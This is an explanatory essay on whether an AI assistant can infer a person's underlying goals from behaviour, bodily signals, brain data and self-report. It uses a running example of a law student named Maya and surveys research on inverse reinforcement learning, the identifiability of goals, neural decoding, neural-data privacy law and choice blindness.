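1. A decoder learned to recognise error responses from EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. To test each person's data, the researchers trained the decoder on the other 11.
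2. During the arm's training, the decoder looked at successive stretches of EEG and estimated the probability *p* that each contained an error response.
3. The arm received a reward of 1 − *p*. If the decoder was 80% sure of an error, the reward was 0.2, and if it was 10% sure, the reward was 0.9.
4. The researchers added this to a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions, and the arm adjusted its behaviour to earn more.

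The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for a few. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward, compared with none with only the task reward and the penalties, and 54% with a detailed reward that the researchers designed by hand. The results varied greatly between runs. The rise from zero to 39% is still impressive with such an unreliable decoder, and it makes sense because the task reward gave the arm almost nothing to learn from until it first succeeded.

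But the brain data came from an existing dataset, recorded from 12 people who never watched the simulated arm. The researchers replayed the recordings to the arm as if they were live. For the recordings to guide the arm, the simulation presumably had to match error recordings to moves that it already counted as bad. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can learn from a signal as noisy as real EEG, but not that the arm learned anything about what the 12 people wanted.

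The second study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same kind of recordings from 12 people, again made in advance, and a similar simulated task. It changed the reward to 0.5 − *p*, so that a probable error now counted against the arm, and multiplied it by a weight:

| Weight on the brain signal | Successful attempts |
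|---|---|
| 0 (task reward and penalties only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain signal. It also had the fewest collisions on average, and the researchers suggest that it became too cautious. In the first study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best. The two reward formulas differ, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a designer can't assume that giving the brain signal more weight will produce a better robot.

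Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) found that a brain response to feedback, closely related to this signal, behaved the same way when people unexpectedly escaped pain as when they unexpectedly missed a reward. This suggests that the response can reflect surprise rather than disapproval. A robot that treated every such response as a punishment could learn to avoid actions that pleasantly surprise people.

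Suppose Maya wore an EEG cap while her assistant declined her sister's birthday dinner, and the cap detected an error response. The assistant could usefully infer that something about that action was wrong or unexpected. It couldn't infer whether to accept the invitation or check with her first, or anything about the law. It may be best for the assistant to treat the signal as a reason to ask her.

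### Choices before awareness and values without choice

Some experiments appear to detect intentions before people are aware of them. In a 2008 study by Soon, Brass and colleagues, people in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, then reported when they had decided. Patterns of brain activity predicted which button they would press up to ten seconds before the reported decision, but with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Lages and Jaworska showed in 2012 that an algorithm could do about as well using only a person's previous presses. The early signal may therefore reflect a leaning or a habit of alternating rather than a decision already made.

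Implanted electrodes do better over shorter periods. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded single brain cells in people who had electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. From these recordings, the researchers could predict a decision to move a finger with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the time the person reported making it.

The first experiment identified which of two buttons people chose, when they had no reason to care which, and the second identified when they moved. If the methods worked perfectly on Maya, the assistant might know a moment early that she was about to lift the piano lid. Neither experiment helps explain why she would lift it or what she wants from the next five years.

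Brain activity can also indicate what a person values when they aren't choosing anything. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, scanned people while they looked at pictures of snack foods. They then fitted a model that linked these responses to later choices, and used it to predict choices about new snacks and choices by new people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method is feasible. It could be useful where choices don't exist or aren't trustworthy, for example when economists want to know how much people value something that nobody sells.

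However, the model was trained on choices, so it learned to predict choices. If someone would pick the cake and regret it, a perfect version of the model would predict the cake. It would also struggle to tell Frankfurt's two addicts apart, since both choose the drug. To find out which addict disowns the craving, a researcher would have to train the model on something else, such as people's considered judgements about their own desires.

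### Decoding language

Words carry much more information than button presses, and decoders can now recover some of them from brain activity. Discover's *We Want to Hear Your Thoughts* describes a system from the University of Texas at Austin that turns fMRI scans into text. Each volunteer spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to podcasts while the system learned how their brain responded to language. It then produced rough paraphrases of new stories they heard or imagined. When one volunteer heard a speaker wonder whether to scream, cry or run away, its paraphrase was about a woman who started to scream and cry. The researchers meant the system to work only with cooperative volunteers, and a model trained on one person didn't seem to transfer to another.

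Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta, also uses scanners that don't require surgery. Dolan reports in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* that 35 skilled typists typed sentences from memory while researchers recorded their brain activity. With MEG, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, a second version raised average word accuracy from 40% to 61%. Brain2Qwerty recovers what people are typing, partly from the signals that control their fingers, so Maya's assistant could get the same information more easily from her keyboard.

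Decoding inner speech, the silent voice in which many people think, is closer to what most people mean by mind-reading. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people with paralysis who had implants in the part of the brain that controls movement. When participants imagined saying sentences, a system decoded the sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy.

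Most of this imagined speech was deliberate, because participants were imagining sentences the researchers had given them. But the researchers also picked up some speech they hadn't asked for, including numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen. To protect private thoughts, they built a version that stayed off until the user imagined a particular phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

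The assistant would have to interpret even a perfect transcript of Maya's inner speech. If she thought "I can't do this any more" as she closed her textbook, the assistant would have the same three explanations to choose from. People also tell themselves things that aren't true. Better decoding gives the assistant more evidence, but it is a separate question whether any amount of brain data could settle what her goal is.

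### Legal limits on collecting the data

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, voice or pulse. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban doesn't cover systems that infer emotion only from the content of someone's writing. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions.

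If Maya lived in the EU, her law school would be banned from using a webcam to detect that she dreaded the exam. The ban wouldn't stop it from detecting that she was exhausted or from analysing the mood of her essays, though data protection law would still apply. The ban also generally wouldn't cover her own assistant reading her watch at home.

The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) explains that a federal bill had not advanced by May, leaving only the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. That ban doesn't require companies to publish a privacy policy or let customers see and delete their data. Colorado and California have extended their privacy laws to neural data. Chile also has special protections, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete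 a former senator's brain recordings.

Companies' own privacy policies often protect brain data poorly. In 2026, *Science* investigated 57 companies that sell devices for recording the brain's electrical signals. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that four had no privacy policy and another 11 had policies that covered only visitors to their websites. According to Tom's Hardware, more than two-thirds explicitly allowed data to be transferred in a corporate deal without the user's consent, so a customer's brain recordings could pass to whoever bought the company.

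*Science* also found companies using customers' recordings to train *brain foundation models*, which learn general patterns from large amounts of brain data and which developers then adapt to particular tasks. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, had trained one on about 50,000 hours of EEG. Its privacy policy didn't explicitly mention this use until the journalists asked about it. Emotiv also updated its policy after their questions, and now says it trains on customers' data only if they opt in. Both companies say they remove identifying details. But customers who object now may be too late, because it is very hard to remove a recording's influence from a trained model.

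Brain foundation models can do good. One from the start-up Piramidal detected nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study with the Cleveland Clinic. But *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that they raise new ethical questions, because brain data used to come from clinics and research projects with strict rules. People who buy a brain-sensing headband have no such protection by default. Security is also a concern. In February, an engineer trying to fix his smart sleep mask found that he could read other users' brainwaves.

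Laws on neural data also leave out most of what Maya's assistant uses. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it probably wouldn't cover a guess about her dread based on her pulse. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, argue that the law should protect information about mental states whether it comes from a brain sensor, a fitness watch or a virtual-reality headset. Their case is strong, because a company that inferred Maya's dread from her heartbeat would know the same thing about her as one that inferred it from an EEG. But a rule that broad would be harder to write, because almost any record of behaviour, including a list of the evenings she played the piano, can reveal something about a person's mind.

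## Checking whether the evidence can determine the goal

A watch, a keyboard log and a brain scanner would all give Maya's assistant more data, but the assistant can determine what she wants from it only if her goal is *identifiable*. A goal is identifiable if an unlimited amount of that kind of data would single it out under the assistant's assumptions.

Having too little data is a different problem. To see the difference, leave exhaustion aside and suppose that Maya is either afraid of the exam or no longer wants to qualify. Of the 100 people who made her request, 50 were in the first group and 20 in the second, so the probability of fear starts at 71%. Suppose also that frightened students play the piano on 60% of evenings, and that Maya goes on playing on six evenings in ten. The table gives the probability that she is afraid:

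| Evenings watched | If students who have given up play on 70% of evenings | If they play on 60% of evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 76% | 71% |
| 100 | 96% | 71% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

In the middle column, the assistant can identify the goal if it watches for long enough. In the last column, fearful students avoid studying exactly as often as indifferent ones, so the posterior stays at the prior however long the assistant watches.

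Some goals can be identified in principle but can't even be approximated from any real experiment. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) describes a man who always chooses the larger of two fractions between 0 and 1. If an experimenter knew his choice for every such pair, and assumed that his preferences had no sudden jumps, she would have to conclude that he likes 1 at least as much as 0. But after any finite number of choices, some preference without jumps fits them all and still ranks 0 above 1. The problem goes away if she also assumes that he prefers more to less. That assumption is reasonable for money but, as the paper notes, not for things people rank differently, such as school places. People also rank law and music differently, so the assumption would be unreasonable there too.

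### Many goals behind the same behaviour

The best-known argument that behaviour can't reveal goals on its own comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. The person's *policy* π is what they would do in every situation, and it comes from applying the planner to the reward function:

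π = *p*(*R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so a lack of data can't be the difficulty. The observer has to work backwards from π to *p* and *R*, which is like being told the product of two numbers and having to say what the numbers were. For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Here are four pairs that fit Maya's evenings:

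| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to study on exactly four evenings and play on exactly six |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She picked the option she liked least every evening |
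| Ignores rewards: produces the same behaviour whatever they are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and her evenings are a reflex |
| Fearful: avoids the books when the exam frightens her | High for qualifying | She wants to be a lawyer |

The first three are the paper's "degenerate" pairs, and only the fourth sounds like something a friend of Maya's would say. But if we write each planner out in full, all four also predict the same behaviour on every future evening, so nothing she does could count against any of them.

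The anti-rational trick also works on sensible explanations. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, we can reverse every reward and replace the planner with one that treats each reward function as the original planner would have treated its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged. For every account in which Maya wants to be a lawyer, there is therefore a corresponding one in which she wants to avoid becoming one.

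An AI can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Its *regret* is how much worse it does, by the person's real reward function, than the best available policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, with no assumptions about the planner, every policy has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function the AI can't rule out.

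### Why the simplest explanation isn't the reasonable one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. We might hope that this would get rid of the Maya who hates all her evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that would print out a description of the thing in question. The argument has four steps:

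1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can run the planner on the reward function and get the behaviour. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the behaviour and a line or two of code, such as "do this whatever the reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A reasonable pair has to contain more. It must specify which actions were mistakes, how serious they were and what caused them.
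4. So a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. It also can't separate the reasonable pair from its mirror image, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program.

The third step is the one open to question. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it with examples of how much detail a realistic account of human error needs. For instance, thinking of an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible in Maya's case too. The shortest description of her evenings is a list of what she did, and calling six of those evenings lapses adds a claim to that list.

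The proofs of the other steps depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

An observer can still infer goals, but needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and can't get all of these from behaviour. Maya's assistant has relied on such assumptions since its first calculation. For example, its designer left the anti-rational Maya out of its tables.

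### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some reward functions differ without ever disagreeing about what to do. If Maya values an evening at the piano at 2 and an evening of study at 1, she will choose just as she would if the values were 20 and 10. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate identify all the changes to a reward function that leave a person's ranking of every possible policy the same. There are three kinds, which can be combined:

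- **Rescaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** moves reward earlier or later, with an adjustment for the delay. Maya might get some of the satisfaction of qualifying when she enrols, and correspondingly less when she qualifies.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the chance outcomes of an action but keeps the average the same.

As long as Maya's circumstances stay the same, the assistant doesn't have to choose between reward functions that differ only in these ways. If her circumstances change, the differences can matter a great deal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. The other directions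 work the same way.

Suppose one agent gets 1 for landing anywhere to the right and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. A second agent gets −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. (These numbers are one set that produces the pattern in the paper.) On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns the second agent (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, the same as the first. Both agents also average −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so an observer can't tell them apart. If someone removes the slipping so that every move goes where the agent intends, the first agent heads right and the second heads left.

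Maya's assistant could run into a milder version of this problem. It might infer rewards that explain her behaviour perfectly under her present timetable, then use them to advise her about a slower one with different delays and odds of passing. Two reward functions that explain her present behaviour equally well could then lead to opposite advice.

### What happens when the rationality model is wrong

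So far the observer's assumptions have been correct but insufficient. An assistant's rationality model will also be wrong to some degree, and some errors are much worse than others. The two papers by Skalse and Abate give these results for an observer with unlimited data. All but the last row assume that the observer uses the Boltzmann rule:

| How the person differs from the observer's model | What the observer can still rely on |
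|---|---|
| Their choices are more or less reliable than assumed (a different *β*) | The full ranking of policies |
| Their errors follow some other pattern, but the best action is always the most frequent | The best policy, but not the ranking of the rest |
| The best action isn't always the most frequent | No guarantee, even about the best policy |
| They discount the future differently, or the odds in their situation differ | No guarantee, however small the difference |
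| They make errors, and the observer assumes they make none | No guarantee |

In the first row, a wrong *β* only rescales the rewards, because the assistant has unlimited data and can adjust the values freely. So *β* affects how quickly the assistant becomes confident, but not which activity it eventually concludes that Maya prefers. Changing *β* changed its conclusion in the earlier calculations because it had only ten evenings of data and fixed the value of her preferred activity at 1.

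The third row is the dangerous one for Maya. If she wants to qualify but fear keeps her at the piano on six evenings in ten, she takes her best action less often than the other, so observing 100 such evenings would mislead the assistant more than observing ten.

The result about discounting depends on potential shaping. Suppose Maya can either take the exam now or take a preparatory course first, and the assistant assumes that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Add 90 to the reward for starting the course and take 100 off the reward for going on to the exam. At a discount of 0.9, the changes cancel out, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so both reward functions fit her behaviour equally well. If she really discounts at 0.95, the changes make the course look worse by 5, which could reverse the decision. Larger offsetting amounts would do the same for an even smaller error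 in the discount. (The numbers are invented, but the construction is Skalse and Abate's.)

Few people would feel great joy on starting a course and almost equal agony on finishing it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, where a single strange reward function is enough to remove the guarantee. Ruling out strange reward functions might restore some guarantees, but the designer would have to be sure they weren't also ruling out the real one.

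Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They first prove a similar worst case, in which the assumed and real behaviour are almost identical but the error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum, measured as a squared distance. However, their proof works by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which is very unlikely in practice. They then prove that, under a condition called *strong log-concavity*:

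Average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × gap between assumed and real behaviour

The gap is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from the best one. Under this condition, a small error in the model can't cause a huge error in the reward, and improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. Roughly, the condition means that if making chocolate more rewarding has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding won't make them more likely to choose vanilla again.

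Fear could break this condition. Up to a point, the more Maya wants to qualify, the more she might study. Beyond that point, she might have so much to lose that she couldn't bear to open the book. The researchers also assume that the reward is identifiable, so their result wouldn't help the assistant choose between explanations that predict she'll spend her evenings the same way.

Their experiments support the optimistic view for simpler errors. In one, 10 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and many crashed short of the landing pad because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate these pilots, then inferred the pad's position from the model's behaviour. The inferred position became more accurate as they made their assumed pilot more like the real ones. But the unknown goal was a single number, and they improved the assumed pilot by mixing in the imitation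 model, which a designer can't do without already having an accurate model of Maya.

Misunderstanding people's errors can also be worse than the errors themselves. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot that always assumed the Boltzmann rule did much worse at inferring rewards than one that knew which bias each simulated person had. Which bias the person had mattered much less than whether the robot knew it. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. The robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

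### Whether richer signals would settle it

Maya's bodily signals might help distinguish fear from indifference if her behaviour in the evenings can't. With the percentages assumed earlier, a bodily reaction to the exam timetable but not to the lecture notes would raise the probability of fear from 71% to 88%, which no number of evenings could do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore no reason to give up on sensors, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour may well predict different measurements.

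But the assistant would still have to decide what the measurements mean for her goal. In a post explaining the result, Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until someone operates a switch, then presses a second button instead. The machine might prefer the first button, and the switch forces it to act against that preference. It might prefer the second, and the switch lets it press the button it wanted all along. Or the switch might change what it prefers. We already know the machine's entire program, so learning more about it couldn't settle which explanation is right. If Maya gave up the piano after a phone call from her father, a complete recording of her brain could leave the same three possibilities open.

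Armstrong and Mindermann give a case where looking inside does help. Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she stays in although her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. We could tell which if we could read her reasoning and see whether she stays in when her chance of winning is high or when it is low. This only works if we can tell which quantity in her brain stands for her chance of winning, and the quantities in a brain have no labels.

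Researchers have had some success inferring goals in artificial systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model to reach a goal square on a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Its behaviour alone doesn't settle whether the key had become a goal or was just a distraction. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could decode roughly where the model took the goal to be and several of its planned moves. But they had set the goal themselves, so they knew what to look for and could check the result. Nobody has a known correct answer for checking inferences about Maya's goals.

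Suppose a perfect scanner showed that Maya felt a strong pull towards the piano and also firmly judged that she should qualify. Both findings could be correct, and the assistant would still need a rule for which one counts as what she wants, which the designer has to provide by choosing a target because the scanner can't.

### What people assume about one another

The most natural objection is that we constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it, even though we can't observe their thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and use it to support their case. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. If human psychology supplies those assumptions, a designer could try to build them into an assistant.

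There is some evidence that it does. The toddler who opened the cabinet for a man with his arms full inferred the man's goal from a failed attempt, which is hard to do without some idea of how attempts fail. But Armstrong and Mindermann give no figures for how often people agree, and they cite evidence of disagreement, including a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The 50 people who judged the lunch trips in Evans and colleagues' experiment also split almost evenly between the café and the donut shop. Even if people did agree, that wouldn't prove them right, since all Maya's colleagues might wrongly think she is lazy.

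In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. The reader said that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is clearly not anti-rational or indifferent to everything. Armstrong replied that any particular absurd reward function is easy to rule out, but a vast number of others remain, and picking out the right one takes much more information.

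Both points seem right. Shared psychology is easily good enough to rule out the possibility that Maya hates every evening of her life. It helps much less in deciding whether she is afraid or has lost interest, since her father and sister might disagree about that even after watching her for years. An assistant that relied on people's assumptions would probably inherit their disagreements too.

### A check for designers

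A designer can't prove that a rationality model is right, but can find out whether a decision depends on it:

1. For each explanation, write down what it predicts for every available signal. If two explanations make the same predictions throughout, collecting more of those signals won't separate them.
2. List several plausible rationality models. Include different kinds of error, such as fear or short-sightedness, as well as different values of *β*.
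3. Work out the posterior under each model, and the action it recommends.
4. If the recommended action changes, see whether the data rule out the models that change it.

Suppose Maya's assistant is deciding whether to keep protecting her evenings or let invitations through. Suppose also that letting them through when she wants to qualify does three times as much harm as protecting her evenings when she doesn't. The assistant should then let invitations through only if the probability that she wants to qualify is below 25%.

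| Rationality model | Probability that she wants to qualify | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and exhaustion keep people from studying as often as indifference does | 80% | Protect |
| Boltzmann rule, *β* = 0.2 | 73% | Protect |
| Lenient model | 57% | Protect |
| Boltzmann rule, *β* = 1 | 35% | Protect |
| Strict model | 12% | Let invitations through |
| Boltzmann rule, *β* = 2 | 7% | Let invitations through |

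The assistant can largely dismiss the last row, because a split of six evenings to four is about 40 times less likely with *β* at 2 than at 0.2. It can't dismiss the strict model as easily, because her evenings are only about twice as likely under the lenient one. The recommendation therefore depends on an assumption that the data can barely be used to test, and the assistant shouldn't let invitations through based on its estimate. A designer who had only varied *β* between 0.2 and 1 would have missed this, because the recommendation is the same at both values.

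The check can also show that an action is safe to take. Telling Maya that she can resit the exam takes a few seconds and would be worth doing under every model in the table, so the assistant can tell her without first working out what she wants.

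## Testing an inferred goal against the person

Trying several rationality models shows a designer how much an estimate depends on its assumptions, but not whether the estimate is right. To check that, the designer would need *ground truth*, an independent record of the correct answer. A watch's estimate of Maya's sleep can be checked against something close to ground truth, because a laboratory can record her brainwaves on the same night. Her latent goal has no such record, because a goal she had already stated wouldn't be latent. If the assistant asks her now, she may report something she has wanted all along, or she may make up her mind on the spot.

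That leaves indirect tests:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: show Maya the inference and ask if it is right | Whether she accepts the description now | Whether she would have accepted a wrong one too |
| Prediction: forecast choices the system hasn't seen | Whether the estimate captures something regular in her behaviour | Which goal is right when two predict the same choices |
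| Later endorsement: ask her again in a year | Whether she stands by the goal after living with it | Whether she held it at the time |
| Simulation: give artificial agents known goals and try to recover them | Whether the method works on agents of that kind | Whether people resemble those agents |

Prediction has the advantage that Maya can't make the assistant look right just by being polite. Later endorsement suits a designer who cares about what she would want on reflection, but she can only judge the life she ended up with. If she leaves the course and is glad a year later, she still doesn't know how she would have felt as a lawyer. People may also come to prefer whatever they think they chose. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe experiments that secretly swapped people's choices, after which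 people liked the option they had rejected more than before. (A system can also produce the endorsement through its own influence.)

The tests of Tempo and the general user model both relied on agreement, which is the easiest evidence to collect but weaker than it seems.

### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

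In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

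Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what could plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the cause. The best evidence is an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from a novel where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions described the baby's messy crib. This description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers seem to have known no more about their own reactions than people who were guessing.

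The researchers admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't tell us how often people are wrong in general. They also studied the causes of people's responses, and they accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. These findings give us reason to doubt Maya when she says "I played because I was tired", but much less reason to doubt her when she says "I still want to qualify".

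### When self-report is accurate

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people report their reasons accurately when the real cause is easy to notice, seems plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. They expect accuracy to fall as time passes. Experts such as stockbrokers can describe their judgements fairly well, perhaps because someone taught them which factors to weigh.

Newer evidence is more favourable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes that varied in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation per person was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another (1 would be a perfect match). It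 was 0.57 when people chose between films.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without these people were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own decisions more accurately than observers who saw all the same choices and could earn money for accuracy. This suggests people weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen.

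In a student thesis by Farber (2026), by contrast, only 12.9% of 471 people choosing between foods gave the top rank to the factor that mattered most in their actual choices. Random guessing among the nine factors would get about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, which may be too few to identify the most important factor, so some of the mismatches could be due to errors in the estimates rather than in people's rankings.

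Maya's reasons for enrolling are harder to report than the reasons people gave for choosing between homes. The people in that study had every feature in front of them and reported their reasons soon afterwards. Nobody gave Maya a list of possible reasons, and "to please my father" might not have occurred to her.

### Agreeing with a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice with as much confidence and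 detail as their real ones, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people do notice the swaps but don't say so. They ran a computer version of the experiment with 64 people, each of whom saw eight swaps. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. People identified 65.5% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

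Within that total, people identified 83% of the unreported swaps when the pictures were colour photographs of varied subjects, but only 29% when they were faces, as in the original experiment. Johansson had also told the BPS Research Digest that interviews with his participants ruled out a reluctance to speak up. Some people probably miss the swap while others notice it but keep quiet, in proportions that depend on the pictures and on how the experimenter asks.

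Maya might accept an assistant's wrong account of her choice because she doesn't notice the error, or she might notice and go along with it. Of the ten people in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment who never objected to a swap, eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. So the assistant shouldn't treat Maya's silence, or even her fluent explanation, as confirmation.

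Direct questions help. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people detected 18.9% of swaps at once and 60.9% at some point, and that most of the later detections came in retrospect. The assistant could therefore tell Maya that some of its statements about her may be wrong and ask her to point out any that are.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People may also agree with a description because it would fit anybody, a tendency psychologists now call the *Forer effect*. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later gave each of them what looked like an individual profile. All the profiles were identical, and he had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. The students rated the profile's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

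An assistant could easily produce the same effect by telling Maya that she has high standards and sometimes wonders whether she is on the right path. That would fit most people who take an evening course. Participants' accuracy ratings of Tempo's strivings would be more informative if compared with their ratings of strivings written for somebody else.

We can treat Maya's agreement as a signal, like her pulse. The lenient model gives a 57% probability that she wants to qualify. Suppose the assistant tells her that she does, and she agrees. If people accept 90% of true statements about themselves and 70% of false ones, her agreement raises the probability only to 63%. If they accept only 20% of false ones, it rises to 86%. These percentages are invented. A designer can estimate the acceptance rate for false statements by including some known to be false, and can lower it by making the statements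 specific.

Maya's "no" has to count as evidence against the inferred goal, just as a "yes" would count for it. If the assistant took "yes" as confirmation and dismissed "no" as repression, no answer could show that it was wrong. Wilson and Dunn note in *Self-Knowledge* that psychologists disagree about whether repression works, and they think people more often fail to know themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible to them.

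### Agents whose goals are known

Simulation avoids these difficulties because the researcher chooses the goals. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had a language model play characters exploring a dungeon in a text-based game. Each character had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. It also had one of nine "belief systems", moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". The researchers trained classifiers to identify both from more than 10,000 games.

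The classifiers identified motivations 98% to 100% of the time, but the best one identified belief systems only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 23.2% for "lawful neutral" characters to 59.4% for "chaotic evil" ones. The researchers' explanation is that a character who wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, while a character who helps a stranger may do so out of compassion, obedience to rules or self-interest. Similarly, it may be easier to tell that Maya is pursuing a law career than whether she is doing it for independence or for her father.

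Accuracy of 98% is unlikely with people. The researchers kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting consistently with its profile. This rule could exclude cases like someone who wants to be a lawyer but plays the piano most evenings. The researchers also designed the treasure to distinguish the four motivations, and such tests are rare in real life.

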